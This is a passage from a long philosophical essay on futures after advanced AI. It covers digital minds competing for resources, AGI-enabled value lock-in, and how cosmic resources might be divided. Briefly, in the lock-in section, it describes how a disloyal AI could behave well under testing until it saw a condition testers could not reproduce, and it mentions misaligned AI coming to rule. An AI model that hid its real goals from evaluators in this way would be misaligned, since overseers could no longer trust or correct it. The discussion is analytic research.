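A harder objection comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value. People whose efforts made no difference couldn't meet that condition. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than we have. Hammerton finds this plausible but incomplete, because Bostrom doesn't defend his own theory of meaning against rivals like Metz's. Bostrom also suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them against it.

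Another reviewer, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, complained that the book surveys possible answers but leaves its main question open. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) found the vision intellectually encouraging but emotionally weak. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander found the arranged purposes a little gimmicky. That criticism is fair for goals invented to fill time, but much less so for caring for a friend who wants your company.

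### Sharing resources with minds that enjoy more

The nurse may also have to share the world with digital minds, computer systems capable of subjective experience. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than any human could from the same resources. The idea comes from another of Nozick's thought experiments, the "utility monster", which gains so much from whatever others give up that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

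Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. Faster hardware might let one live thousands of subjective years in a single calendar year. Engineers could remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. They might also create pleasures as intense as the worst pain. Natural selection did little to favor such pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire but gains little from any one meal.

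Even digital minds with ordinary pleasures could need far less energy than humans. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Anyone who thinks scarce resources should go where they do the most good would then have a strong reason to give them to digital minds rather than to a human.

She could lose out even if nobody accepted that principle. Suppose a government pays eight billion people a basic income of $30,000 a year each. If it then has to share the same money equally with 800 billion digital minds, everyone gets about $297 a year, which might be plenty for software but wouldn't feed a person. Humans would also have only 1% of the votes, so they couldn't stop the majority from changing the tax system or the property laws. Owning shares would protect the nurse better than a basic income at first,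 because many moral views don't require people to give away their property, but she would lose that protection if the majority changed those laws.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument confuses the possibility that one digital mind could benefit more than a human from the same resources with the possibility that a huge number of them could together outweigh humanity. The basic-income example depends only on there being many digital minds. Limits on copying could therefore protect the nurse's payments, but they wouldn't address the claim to resources of a single mind with an enormous capacity for happiness.

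Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. If people could make unlimited copies of themselves, governments would probably require them to pay for the copies' upkeep or share their votes with the copies, and the same rules could apply to software. A ban on all digital minds claiming benefits would be harder to defend because, they argue, an upload of the nurse would have the same moral status as she does if it had the same abilities and experiences.

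They also propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would lose almost nothing by accepting it. Humans could do very well too, because 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The agreement would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny and much slower minority. Engineers could design most digital minds to want to uphold it, but that would be another case of manufactured consent, and many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them obedient.

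For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in fields such as AI research, philosophy and forecasting about digital minds with at least roughly a human capacity for well-being. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030, and a 50% chance that they will exist by 2050. People who already considered digital minds important were probably more likely to take part. But Caviola and Saad also cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and the American public gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050.

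For many other questions, respondents assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimates implied that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans. Most respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries would account for much of that capacity. The median share of digital well-being they assigned to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity was 7.5% after ten years, and the most common answer was zero. So the nurse would probably face competition from large numbers of digital minds before she faced any utility monsters.

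It may also be hard to tell which systems have a claim at all. The median respondent expected 14% of conversational AI systems to say falsely that they have experiences, and 11.5% of real digital minds to deny falsely that they do. Respondents leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have good lives on the whole, though 20% expected the balance to be negative. They predicted moderate public support within a decade for protecting digital minds from harm, but little for giving them full civil rights. If that is right, digital minds would not threaten the nurse's vote or basic income for a while, even if many of them were conscious and needed the resources more than she did.

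## Could an outcome be made permanent?

Political arrangements have always ended. If a government takes away the nurse's vote or her income, she can hope that a later one will give them back. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove that hope by keeping an arrangement in place for millions of years. The same technology could protect her rights for just as long.

### What counts as lock-in

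Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society or of a life is fixed for a very long time and is very hard to undo. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines the moment of lock-in by what an observer could predict. This imagined observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but can't foresee chance events such as the weather. Before lock-in, the observer would be notably uncertain about the feature's long-run future. Afterwards, far fewer outcomes would have a realistic chance.

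Their main concern is "global value lock-in", in which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others. They use the term only when this lasts at least millions of years, but a much shorter period would still matter to the nurse. If she could expect to live another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, a regime that lasted 2,000 years would probably outlive her.

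Something can last a long time without being locked in. The Japanese monarchy is well over a thousand years old, but the Allies could have abolished it in 1945, and nobody in the year 800 had good reason to expect it to last this long.

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. Such an outcome may not be locked in, even if changing it would be expensive. For example, the side of the road a country drives on is path-dependent, and it usually stays the same because switching is expensive, but Sweden switched in 1967.

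Extinction fits the definition, though unlike an institution, it needs no one to maintain it. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, the probability that our region stayed empty would be 25%. Human extinction would then mainly affect who lived there, though the people alive at the time would still die.

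MacAskill sees no sharp line between lock-in and strong, lasting path dependence. He also points out that counting only outcomes nobody could reverse would miss important cases, such as a dictator who could change his policies any day but never does. "Very hard to undo" therefore has to include arrangements that somebody could undo but almost certainly won't.

### How an institution could last

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AI made full automation possible, people could store detailed values without loss, build institutions that faithfully pursue them, and protect those institutions for at least millions of years.

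Written laws record too little to settle every new case. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, for example. But an AGI could discuss a constitution with its founders at length, including how to apply it in unusual situations, and they could store the whole AGI system. If brain emulation worked, they could store their own minds. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. If copies were kept in many places, no local disaster could destroy the record.

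The institution would also need staff who wanted to carry out those values. Human staff always have other desires, such as status and survival. AI staff might not, but only if developers could align them, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem, because human-level AI would be enough. The institution's AI could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban competing systems that were more capable but less trustworthy. Its founders might also accept an AI that shared most of their values, since the alternative would be handing power to successive human generations. If developers fail at alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule rather than ordinary politics to return.

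Even an aligned AI might change as it learned. Error correction can ensure that a computer runs a program correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still acquire new goals. Suppose an AI must preserve democracy and has to decide whether digital minds may vote. It would need to learn about those minds to answer, and what it learned might change what it understands by "democracy".

The proposed remedy is to keep returning to the institution's original AI. For a hard question, the institution could start several fresh copies of it, brief each one differently and compare their answers. Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned more. A complete reset at every step sets *k* to 1 in the earlier model of drifting wants, so the typical distance from the starting point stays at 1 however many steps there are.

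The institution could also test its systems in simulated emergencies, but a disloyal system might behave well until it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. To catch such a system, the testers would have to find its real goals by examining its internal workings, which researchers can so far do only in part. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider disturbing arguments, or halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

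To resist outside threats, the institution would need a large majority of the world's economic and military power behind it from the start. Finnveden and colleagues assume this, and the earlier discussion of coups and AI takeover covers how it might happen. Loyal machines could then do all the essential work and watch everyone else. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so using that much computing to watch one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, which would reduce the annual cost to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. This much surveillance may not be necessary if the institution could stop people from acquiring weapons that threatened it and from settling space beyond its control.

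Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift. They are most confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. To survive for trillions of years, it would have to leave before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last that long.

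### The arithmetic of a million years

If an institution has the same chance *h* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The table gives the highest value of *h* that still leaves a 90% chance of survival.

| Time to survive | Highest yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 40 years, the rest of an ordinary life for the nurse | 1 in 380 |
| 1,400 years, her life expectancy in Bostrom's model | 1 in 13,000 |
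| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 9.5 billion |

Natural disasters alone could make an institution unlikely to last a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of permanently ending human civilisation this century. At that rate, about one in a million per year, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI institution would therefore have to be much tougher than human civilisation to be likely to last that long. It might be, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. Machines that ran on nuclear power or stored energy could wait for the dust to clear.

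Redundancy helps with smaller faults. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its founding AI and checks them once a year. Each copy has a probability *p* = 0.001 of failing the check, and the majority then repairs any copy that disagrees. The institution loses its values only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003

With five copies, at least three have to fail together, and the probability is about 10*p*³, or one in a hundred million.

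| Number of copies | Chance of losing the values at each check | Chance of surviving a million yearly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | 5% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Computation as well as storage can be made reliable in this way, with a modest increase in the number of steps. To keep the error rate constant, a computation that would otherwise take *w* steps needs a number proportional to *w* log *w*. The repairs are essential because, if nobody replaced faulty copies, each copy would have an even chance of having failed after 693 years, and the majority would be as likely to be wrong as right.

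The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a meteor that hits a computer and damages all its data at once. Keeping the copies far apart protects against this, but not against a design flaw they all share, a malicious update sent to all of them, or an argument that persuades every copy because they all reason alike.

Suppose 1% of failures have a common cause of this kind. There is then a one in 100,000 chance each year that all the copies fail together, however many there are. Over a million years this would happen about ten times on average, and the chance of it never happening is about one in 22,000.

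Using AI systems with different backgrounds would make shared faults rarer. But the systems must still have the same values, which limits how much they can differ, and nobody knows how often they would fail together. The arithmetic is therefore good evidence that stored data could last for millions of years, but much weaker evidence that an AI's judgement could.

### What has ended regimes before

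Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky asks what obstacles stopped them and which of these technology could remove. The table adapts his list of them and adds examples.

| What has ended regimes | Example | What advanced technology could do |
|---|---|---|
| Death of rulers | After Stalin died in 1953, his successors ended his mass terror | Halt ageing, or put uploads or AI systems in charge |
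| Revolt | In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to shoot | Replace soldiers with loyal machines and detect plots early |
| Changed beliefs | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Let rulers choose the values of the next generation |
| Shortage and natural disaster | Droughts probably helped to bring down Maya cities | Forecast disasters and store enough energy to survive them |
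| Foreign rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | Perhaps nothing, unless one power dominates the world |

Many governments have also chosen change to improve people's lives. Karnofsky suggests that this motive could weaken once technology has made most of the improvements it can, and that a government might then prefer to keep things the same.

*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes an extreme case in which the ruler of a virtual world programs it to return to an earlier state whenever someone else is about to take power. The reset could include the inhabitants, so they wouldn't remember their revolution. Outsiders could still destroy the computer, but it might be light years away from anyone who wanted to.

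Removing only one cause of change may do little to make an outcome permanent. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A regime that faces five separate dangers, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year, would last about 20 years on average. If technology removed four of those dangers, the regime would last about 100 years, still far short of a million years. Permanence therefore depends on the danger that is hardest to remove, which Karnofsky thinks is competition between societies.

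### Would rivals keep the world changing?

Hanson had criticised Karnofsky's earlier account of lock-in on this point. According to Karnofsky, Hanson argued that societies would keep competing, and that a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad. Japan, for example, had almost given up guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

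Karnofsky replies that competition might end in any of several ways. Whoever first automated scientific research might gain a lead that nobody could close. Rival powers might foresee this and agree to divide the galaxy. Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Whether any of these happens depends on things nobody knows yet, including how fast an intelligence explosion would go and whether rivals could enforce such an agreement. Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone found a better way to attack.

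Even if competition continued, Karnofsky thinks its results might be predictable. The most ambitious and hardest-working digital beings would multiply until they filled the galaxy, and they might do little except strive for resources. Governments could rise and fall while daily life stayed the same. This would count as lock-in under Finnveden's definition, although nobody would have chosen it.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2022, when he reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change, and software becomes unusable over time even though it can't die. He concludes that MacAskill's argument works only if a power with stable values takes over the world, and he doubts that any AI would outgrow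 everyone else quickly enough to do so. Even a world government, he adds, would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

These comparisons are convincing evidence against the claim that immortality alone leads to lock-in, but they are less convincing when applied to an institution that actively prevents change. Firms change partly because they hire new people, and software stops working largely because people change the systems around it. An institution that could reset its staff and control its surroundings would avoid both problems. Hanson's doubt about a takeover is harder to answer, because Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution without showing that one is likely. His point about aliens is a reason to avoid the word "forever", but a billion years is still far longer than any period that matters to the nurse.

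### Later discoveries and changes of heart

A new invention could still threaten a regime without rivals. Finnveden and colleagues think a powerless group would be unlikely to overtake a dominant power this way, because the dominant power could adopt the invention itself. Discoveries might also run out once a civilisation reached "technological maturity", having invented all the major technologies. Until then, nobody can be sure what remains to be found. Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure about computer security, since an attack might do more damage in a world with one central authority than in a divided one.

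The regime could ban research, but if it did so too early, it might be stuck on Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years. That would prevent the regime from lasting a trillion years but not from lasting a million.

Moral discoveries could also make values hard to preserve. If careful thinkers everywhere would eventually reach the same moral conclusions, institutions that kept investigating moral questions would end up with similar values wherever they began. Finnveden and colleagues accept that in this case, only institutions that refused to investigate certain philosophical questions could preserve very different values. Values might then be more likely to survive unchanged if their defenders were unwilling to examine them.

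Rulers might also choose to reform the system. A dictator could become kinder or give up power, and founders could build an institution that only a popular vote could change. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they couldn't alter if they changed their minds.

MacAskill considers such reform possible, but fears that a world dictator would be unlikely to reflect seriously because he would never have to hear an opposing view. People might also edit their own minds to prevent a change of heart. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself incapable of doubting his faith. Designers could create citizens who sincerely loved the regime, so the regime would need no secret police. Such technology could remove people's desire for reform as well as their ability to achieve it.

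Values might change a lot before anything made them permanent. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* notes that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern attitudes to sex and religion. It leaves open whether a superintelligent civilisation would preserve its goals, and warns that any it did preserve might be very different from ours.

### From ten years to a million

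Rulers could make their power permanent without starting from a million-year plan. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

Suppose the rulers have a 5% chance of losing power in each period. The first period lasts ten years, and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Seventeen periods cover more than a million years, and the rulers have a 42% chance of keeping power through all of them. If the risk also halves with each period, their chance of never losing power is about 90%. But if every period lasts ten years and the risk stays at 5%, they have an even chance of losing power within about 135 years.

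These figures are invented, but they show that rulers could start with a yearly risk far above one in ten million, provided it kept falling. For that, they would have to learn to protect themselves faster than new dangers appeared. The point of no return might therefore come long before anyone had the technology for a million-year regime, and people at the time might not recognise it.

Two countries could also create lasting effects without a dictator by making a treaty and having AI systems in both enforce it. Space settlement might make the distribution of property permanent too. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems were easy to defend, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. They would be the most powerful at the time under a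 "finders keepers" rule, or the richest if the star systems were auctioned.

MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he expects the variance in the value of humanity's whole future to fall by about a third by 2100. He attributes most of that fall to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is his own judgement and doesn't come from a model.

### Possible, likely and desirable

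Even if lock-in is technically possible, people might not want it or manage to agree on it, but they would have some strong motives. If AI accelerated politics and war along with research, leaders might face decades' worth of upheaval in a single year. They would need unusually stable institutions to get through an ordinary lifetime safely, and once they had built those, making them last longer might take little extra effort. Treatments for ageing would give them even more reason to hold on to power. The desire to suppress rival beliefs could be another motive. In the thirteenth century, a crusade to wipe out an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France killed about 200,000 people.

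Karnofsky notes that an open society could become locked in at any time, whereas a locked-in society rarely gets the chance to become open again. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% each year, the probability that it had happened would be 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls, but an open society might get steadily better at preventing lock-in, just as rulers might get better at keeping power. Finnveden and colleagues would say that such a society had already stabilised one of its features, its openness.

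Critics also dispute the history behind these warnings. MacAskill's book compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that society is relatively easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that early flexibility tends to give way to rigidity. Past examples can't settle this, because nobody has yet had the technology that is supposed to cause that rigidity.

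A million-year lock-in therefore remains speculative, since it needs reliable alignment, almost no shared faults and an end to serious competition. A lock-in of a few centuries is more plausible because it could withstand a yearly risk of failure thousands of times as high. It could still last for much of a person's life if lifespans were greatly extended.

Some lock-in might be good. A permanent ban on slavery would protect people without prescribing how they live, and most governments would probably like to rule out weapons that could destroy civilisation. MacAskill thinks if lock-in is unavoidable, the locked-in values should be open-minded and exploratory. But he would prefer to remove the risk altogether, according to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023).

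He also recognises the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in later. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to limit competition and protect a long period of moral reflection could itself freeze values in place. This problem is serious even for a ban on slavery, because an institution that could enforce the ban for a million years could probably enforce much worse laws too. Its founders would need to limit what else it could do.

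They would also have to word the ban very carefully. If it protected only human beings, it might allow people to own conscious digital minds for as long as it lasted. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the AI systems inside such an institution might deserve moral concern. If those systems were conscious, an institution meant to prevent slavery might be practising a form of it by creating them to serve it and erasing their memories whenever their loyalty was in doubt.

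## Could lives be fixed in arbitrary arrangements?

A permanent arrangement can be good, as a lasting ban on slavery would be. The fear is that people might spend very long lives under rules, shares of wealth or ways of living that arose by accident and that nobody could justify to them. Whether that could happen depends partly on what "arbitrary" means.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People sometimes call an arrangement arbitrary because it could easily have been different. They may also mean that what people get under it doesn't depend on what they deserve or need, or that nobody could justify it to those it binds. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory on this last idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He asks whether anyone looking for principles that others could accept could reasonably reject a given principle.

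An arrangement can be arbitrary in only one of these senses.

| Arrangement | Could easily have gone otherwise | Ignores desert and need | Unjustifiable to those it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council decides by a single vote that its clinic will treat the sickest patients first | Yes | No | No |
| Every adult in a modern democracy has one vote | No | Yes | No |
| A conqueror nobody could have stopped takes kidneys by force from healthy people and gives them to the patients who need them most | No | No | Yes |

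People have a serious complaint about an arrangement only if nobody could justify it to them. An accidental origin is at most a reason to suspect that nobody could. If a clinic was approved by a close vote, for example, the closeness of the vote gives its patients nothing to complain about. Discussions of the singularity nevertheless focus mostly on accidents of history, because so much may depend on who is ahead in a particular year.

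### Rawls and Nozick on unearned advantages

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected to economies in which people's shares depend on talent and family background. He called these factors "arbitrary from a moral point of view", since nobody deserves to be born clever or to have rich parents. He thought some of the ways institutions respond to luck were unjust, but not luck itself. He argued that if people had to choose the rules without knowing who they would be, they would allow unequal incomes only where the inequality helps the worst off. For example, a surgeon may earn more than a hospital porter if the higher pay attracts surgeons the porter will one day need.

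This defence of inequality is much weaker for cosmic resources, the matter and energy beyond Earth. Paying surgeons more can lead to more surgery, but giving someone a thousand galaxies doesn't create more galaxies. A follower of Rawls could still accept a large reward promised in advance, say to whoever made superintelligence safe, if the worst off gained from the promise.

Robert Nozick replied to Rawls in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve. In his theory, someone's holdings are just if she acquired them fairly or if their rightful owner chose to transfer them to her. He imagined a society that starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. A million people then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play basketball, and he ends up with $250,000. Nozick saw no injustice in this result because everyone chose to pay.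 He added that a government could restore the original distribution only by continually interfering with what people freely do.

Nozick's theory justifies the wealth of today's owners only if the history behind it was fair, and that history includes conquest and slavery. He accepted that societies might have to correct for past injustice, and thought a rough rule for doing so might resemble Rawls's principle. He also held that people can't claim an unowned thing if this makes others worse off, so someone who owns the only waterhole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes. Claiming a distant star might harm nobody today but harm a person born centuries later, who finds every star taken.

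The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a related objection in 1977. Chamberlain's fans agree to the trade, but their children, who will grow up in a more unequal society, have not agreed to it. An ordinary fortune may shrink or disappear within a few generations. If a fortune lasted a million years, nearly everyone affected by the original trade would, like those children, never have agreed to it.

### The argument and its missing step

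The argument that people could be stuck in arbitrary arrangements has four premises:

1. During a singularity, the first allocations of property, power and ways of life will depend largely on accidents of timing and design.
2. Advanced technology can preserve those allocations.
3. The people who benefit will want to preserve them.
4. Later people will be unable to undo them.

Accidents of timing matter for individuals. An investor who bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia at the end of 2022 held shares worth about nine times as much two years later. If cosmic resources went to people in proportion to their wealth on some date, her portion would depend heavily on the date chosen. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, the delay to superintelligence lasts ten years, long enough for many fortunes to appear or vanish. Countries' success depends less on accident, because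 rich countries with many engineers were always likely to lead.

The technology might preserve an arrangement for a few centuries, and more speculatively for millions of years. Property in space raises another problem, because if someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a solution that the AI Futures Project mentions in a supplement on governing space. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony, stop any further probe that didn't carry a copy of it, and enforce a short code: respect property, don't destroy the universe and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale.

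Forethought accepts that this would be a form of lock-in and would oppose it unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen could enforce only the code. A shared bug could endanger every colony at once. Engineers could use many different designs to prevent this, but then at least one would be more likely to be faulty. *On owning galaxies* expresses doubt that property would survive at all, and calls it a lack of imagination to expect that people will swap AI shares for galaxies.

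The timing of rules partly determines whether those who benefit would resist change. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes that people agree now to use no more than an eighth of the Solar System, because it may be much harder to impose limits once competing interests exist. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years, so it would go from using an eighth of the resources to using them all in about 60 years.

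Privileged people sometimes give up what they have. On the night of 4 August 1789, French nobles in the National Assembly renounced many of their feudal rights, but peasants were burning manor houses at the time. If machines could put down any revolt, the privileged would no longer have to fear one, and only kinder motives could lead them to make such a sacrifice.

The claim that later people couldn't undo an allocation is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on the rules people adopt at the start. If galaxies sold for almost nothing, a government a thousand years later might declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the buyers' probes. Nightwatchmen that protected the original sale would prevent this. Forethought wants them to accept new instructions from a legitimate source, such as a vote of all citizens, but this would work only until the expansion of the universe stops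 messages from Earth reaching distant settlements.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a treaty passes by a single vote, gives everyone an equal share of cosmic resources, reserves equal shares for everyone born later, and can never change. Its origin is an accident, the technology preserves it, its beneficiaries support it and nobody can undo it, but it's hard to see who could reasonably reject its terms. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the allocations people are likely to preserve are ones they couldn't justify to those who come off worst. A bad law that may be tolerable when people can repeal it next year is much harder to justify if it will bind their descendants for a million years.

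### How *AI 2040* would divide the galaxies

*AI 2040* is a useful test of that extra premise because it describes a future its creators hope for. In the scenario, the United States and China monitor each other's AI chips to enforce a decade of caution before superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the scenario for a podcast, stress that this delay is meant to be reversible. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the Citizen's Dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

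The division of the galaxies comes later, in an epilogue and the supplement on space. Alexander says the team kept it out of the main text because officials in Washington might find auctions for galaxies strange.

In the epilogue, people everywhere receive claims on cosmic resources, which they can sell. Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, apply wherever people settle. Buyers can pay for claims with assets on Earth, so people who were rich before AGI end up owning far more of space than others, and their property rights are permanent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this creates a lasting underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards. It also considers setting aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically.

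There is a reasonable case for giving everyone claims that they can sell. Everyone would get something, including people in countries with no AI industry. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so the nurse might prefer a house by the sea to her part of it, and a ban on the sale would leave both her and the buyer worse off in their own judgment. The supplement describes even a waiting period before sales as somewhat paternalistic. A plan that took existing wealth from the rich would also have little chance of winning political support. Agreeing on rules early could also reduce conflict. According to the supplement, people who expected space to be divided by bargaining power would spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce its risks.

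One critic of the epilogue argues that its scenario creates the same incentive. If wealth when AGI arrives decides how much of the universe people can buy, they have good reason to take reckless bets and to oppose safety measures that might delay their profits. The critic also fears that politicians will hear that a permanent underclass is acceptable and forget the condition that everyone in it must be rich. Even so, the critic considers the scenario better than at least 95% of realistic futures, and objects only to treating this part of it as good enough.

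The critic compares the claims to the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens in 1992, which entitled them to shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that this would happen with galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people.

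Rough arithmetic supports the commenter. The matter within reach is equivalent to about 20 billion Milky Ways, so ten billion people would get two each. If everyone wanted $1 million for their share, all of today's wealth, about $500 trillion, would buy out only 5% of them. Average wealth grows about 200-fold in the scenario, which would be more than enough at that price, but the sellers would be richer too and would probably ask for more. Many Russians sold their vouchers because inflation had wiped out their savings, but nobody with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would be that desperate. Ownership could still become very unequal, because some people care much less about the distant future than others and would sell first.

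In Nozick's theory, such sales would be fair if the initial division was fair and the buyers had acquired their money justly. Equal claims would be a much better starting point than most property has had. But the buyers' fortunes could still derive from past injustice.

### Would more resources buy a longer life?

The critic's main argument is that the epilogue would distribute years of life, not just luxuries. A mind needs energy to run, and a person with a thousand galaxies has about a thousand times as much usable energy as a person with one, so she could live about a thousand times as long. When people die would then depend on how wealthy they happened to be in one decade.

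This is true only if people die because they run out of energy. They might also die in accidents or be murdered, however much energy they own. Suppose a person has enough resources for *T* years and a constant chance *m* of dying from some other cause each year. Her life expectancy is

(1 − *e*⁻ᵐᵀ)/*m*

The table compares someone who can afford 10,000 years with someone who has a thousand times as much.

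| Yearly risk of death from other causes | Resources for 10,000 years | Resources for 10 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07%, as in Bostrom's model | 1,427 years | 1,429 years |
| 1 in a million | 9,950 years | 1 million years |
| 1 in a billion | 10,000 years | 9.95 million years |

With Bostrom's death rate, the richer person can expect to live less than two years longer. Her wealth matters a lot only once other dangers have almost disappeared. She might use some of it to reduce those dangers, for example by storing backup copies of her mind in many places, so wealth and safety aren't completely separate.

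A single galaxy also holds far more than 10,000 years' worth of energy. A mind that used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, could run for around 100 million billion years on the energy the Sun gives off in one second, if anyone could store it. The owner of one galaxy would run short only after far longer than that, or if she wanted a much larger mind or a huge number of copies. The critic accepts that she would live extremely long, but thinks permanent inequality would still be wrong.

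The argument is stronger for people who sell everything. Someone who exchanges her claim for a house and then lives for thousands of years may need energy she no longer owns. The critic points out that people in rich countries no longer die in famines but still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. As technology removes old causes of death, lack of money can become the one that remains. Whether anyone can end up with nothing is therefore more important than the gap between one galaxy and a thousand.

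### Remedies

The most direct way to prevent that is to give people shares they can't sell. The critic would also forbid owners to pledge their shares as security for a loan or lease them out for a thousand years. Many laws already impose limits like this: most countries ban the sale of organs, Americans can't sign over their future Social Security payments, and nobody can legally sell herself into slavery. The rule might be fairly easy to enforce if nightwatchmen refused to recognise a sale.

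Unsellable shares would stop the nurse from making trades she had good reason to want. The critic replies that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. A partial ban might be enough. She could sell most of her share but would have to keep enough for a very long and comfortable life. People born later are a harder problem. If everyone alive in 2040 received a permanent share and nobody else did, a baby's fortune would depend on whether she was born before or after the deadline.

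Another remedy is to leave most of the resources unallocated. One option in the supplement is to distribute 10% at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The critic suggests dividing space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and later generations would decide about each further 1,000-light-year shell through a competition or civic process. The first region contains roughly ten million stars, or about 0.01% of the Milky Way's stars, so the first owners would get very little of the total. Waiting would also sacrifice little at first, because probes can't travel faster than light and would need at least 1,000 years to reach the next shell.

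With several rounds, people can correct earlier mistakes, and those born later get a turn. But some might cheat by copying themselves. If each copy got a share or vote in the next round, a person who doubled her copies every week would outnumber today's population in 33 weeks. The critic proposes counting all copies of a person as one. This seems right when the copies are new, but after a thousand years apart two copies could be as different as sisters, and it would be hard to justify giving each of them half a share. People could also raise huge families of loyal children. A ban on forcibly shaping children's loyalties might prevent the worst cases, though nearly all parents influence their children to some degree.

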